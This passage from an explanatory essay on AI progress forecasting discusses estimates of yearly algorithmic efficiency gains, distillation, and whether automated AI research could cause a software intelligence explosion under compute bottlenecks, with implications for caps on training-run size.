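5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This calculation needs no estimate of compute. All three methods gave similar dates, and the team moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the same people chose the settings for each method and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced their choices. The AI Futures Project also estimated that real progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Its forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible.

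### The current rate of software progress

Forecasts made in the mid-2020s often used a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Anson Ho's best guess for 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is a tenfold gain, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is Ho's personal view. It includes the gains from better data and from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions or reason through problems. In the invented case of a millionfold gap, his range has these effects:

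| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Wait if compute grows 4-fold a year | Wait if compute is fixed | Compute's share when it grows 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years | 19.9 years | 67% |
| 10 | 3.7 years | 6.0 years | 38% |
| 50 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 26% |

Compute's share of recent progress could be anywhere from a quarter to two thirds, and the yearly gain from better algorithms is uncertain by a factor of 25. That uncertainty changes the forecast wait by a factor of only about 2.5 if compute keeps growing, but by a factor of almost six if compute stays fixed.

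Ho himself finds a tenfold gain a year hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not radically different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains help explain the high figure, but is not sure they are enough.

One source of fast measured progress is distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone train a model better than the best so far, and forecasts of new abilities depend on that kind of progress.

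This distinction also affects the highest estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later models matched an ability that earlier ones had already reached. The compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year from 2023 to 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version objects that this result depends heavily on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute without a large advance over the most efficient methods of the time.

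Growth rates can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures. Models that reason at length before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several developments together caused this change, including the use of more computation to answer questions, which a count of training compute does not cover. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra reports that her January 2026 forecasts about software engineering already looked much too conservative within weeks.

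### Whether software can accelerate without more compute

If AI systems take over AI research, better software could let them do more research on the same chips, and that research could improve the software further. Researchers call this possibility a software intelligence explosion. Whether it can happen depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings.

In a simple model, software efficiency is proportional to E^r, where E is all the research effort so far and r measures the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the cumulative effort doubles efficiency. Suppose that doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and that nothing else limits them. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

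| Returns, r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | the same |
| 2 | 0.71 times |

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, all later doublings together would take less than two and a half more years. Real progress would run into physical limits long before that, but it could be extremely fast for a while. If r is 0.5, the process would soon fade.

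Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho cites an argument by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that these estimates are too low because they assume that software improves only threefold a year. Ho writes that a tenfold rate would raise r several-fold. Under the definition above, r would only about double, since ln 10 is about 2.1 times ln 3, but that would still raise many of the estimates above 1.

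Scale dependence is a reason to lower the forecasts again. If much of the past gain came from using a few methods in larger training runs, researchers' effort accounts for less of it. A large number of AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips could not count on the same source of progress. Ho knows of no model of an intelligence explosion that takes this into account.

Experiments are another possible bottleneck. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Finding out which ones work takes large training runs, which extra researchers don't supply. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecast that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable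 and rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so their model cannot count as evidence against one. Training also takes time. When the AI Futures Project included the need to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, very fast accelerations became less likely in its forecast.

Those who think an explosion is possible can reply that automated AI researchers might discover methods that save a great deal of compute at every scale, or switch to research that needs fewer large experiments. Ho doubts such methods are easy to find, because human researchers would probably have found them already, but he cannot rule it out. Better data may be a more promising route. He notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. AI systems might keep making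 progress by building better practice tasks for their successors.

Forethought adds that scale dependence could even make a late explosion more likely. AI researchers with enough chips for runs of 10³² FLOP might then find many improvements that nobody could have found with 10²⁷. In that case, the slow rate measured at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP would be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

Ho concludes that a software explosion is less likely than he used to think, though he thinks compute bottlenecks are not strong enough to rule it out. He gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

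The same dispute affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of scale, then after ten years a run at the cap would be as effective as a run 59,000 times larger today, and the agreement would also have to restrict research. With Forethought's 13-month doubling time at fixed compute, the gain would be about 600-fold. The cap would then hold back AI for longer, but it would still become considerably weaker.
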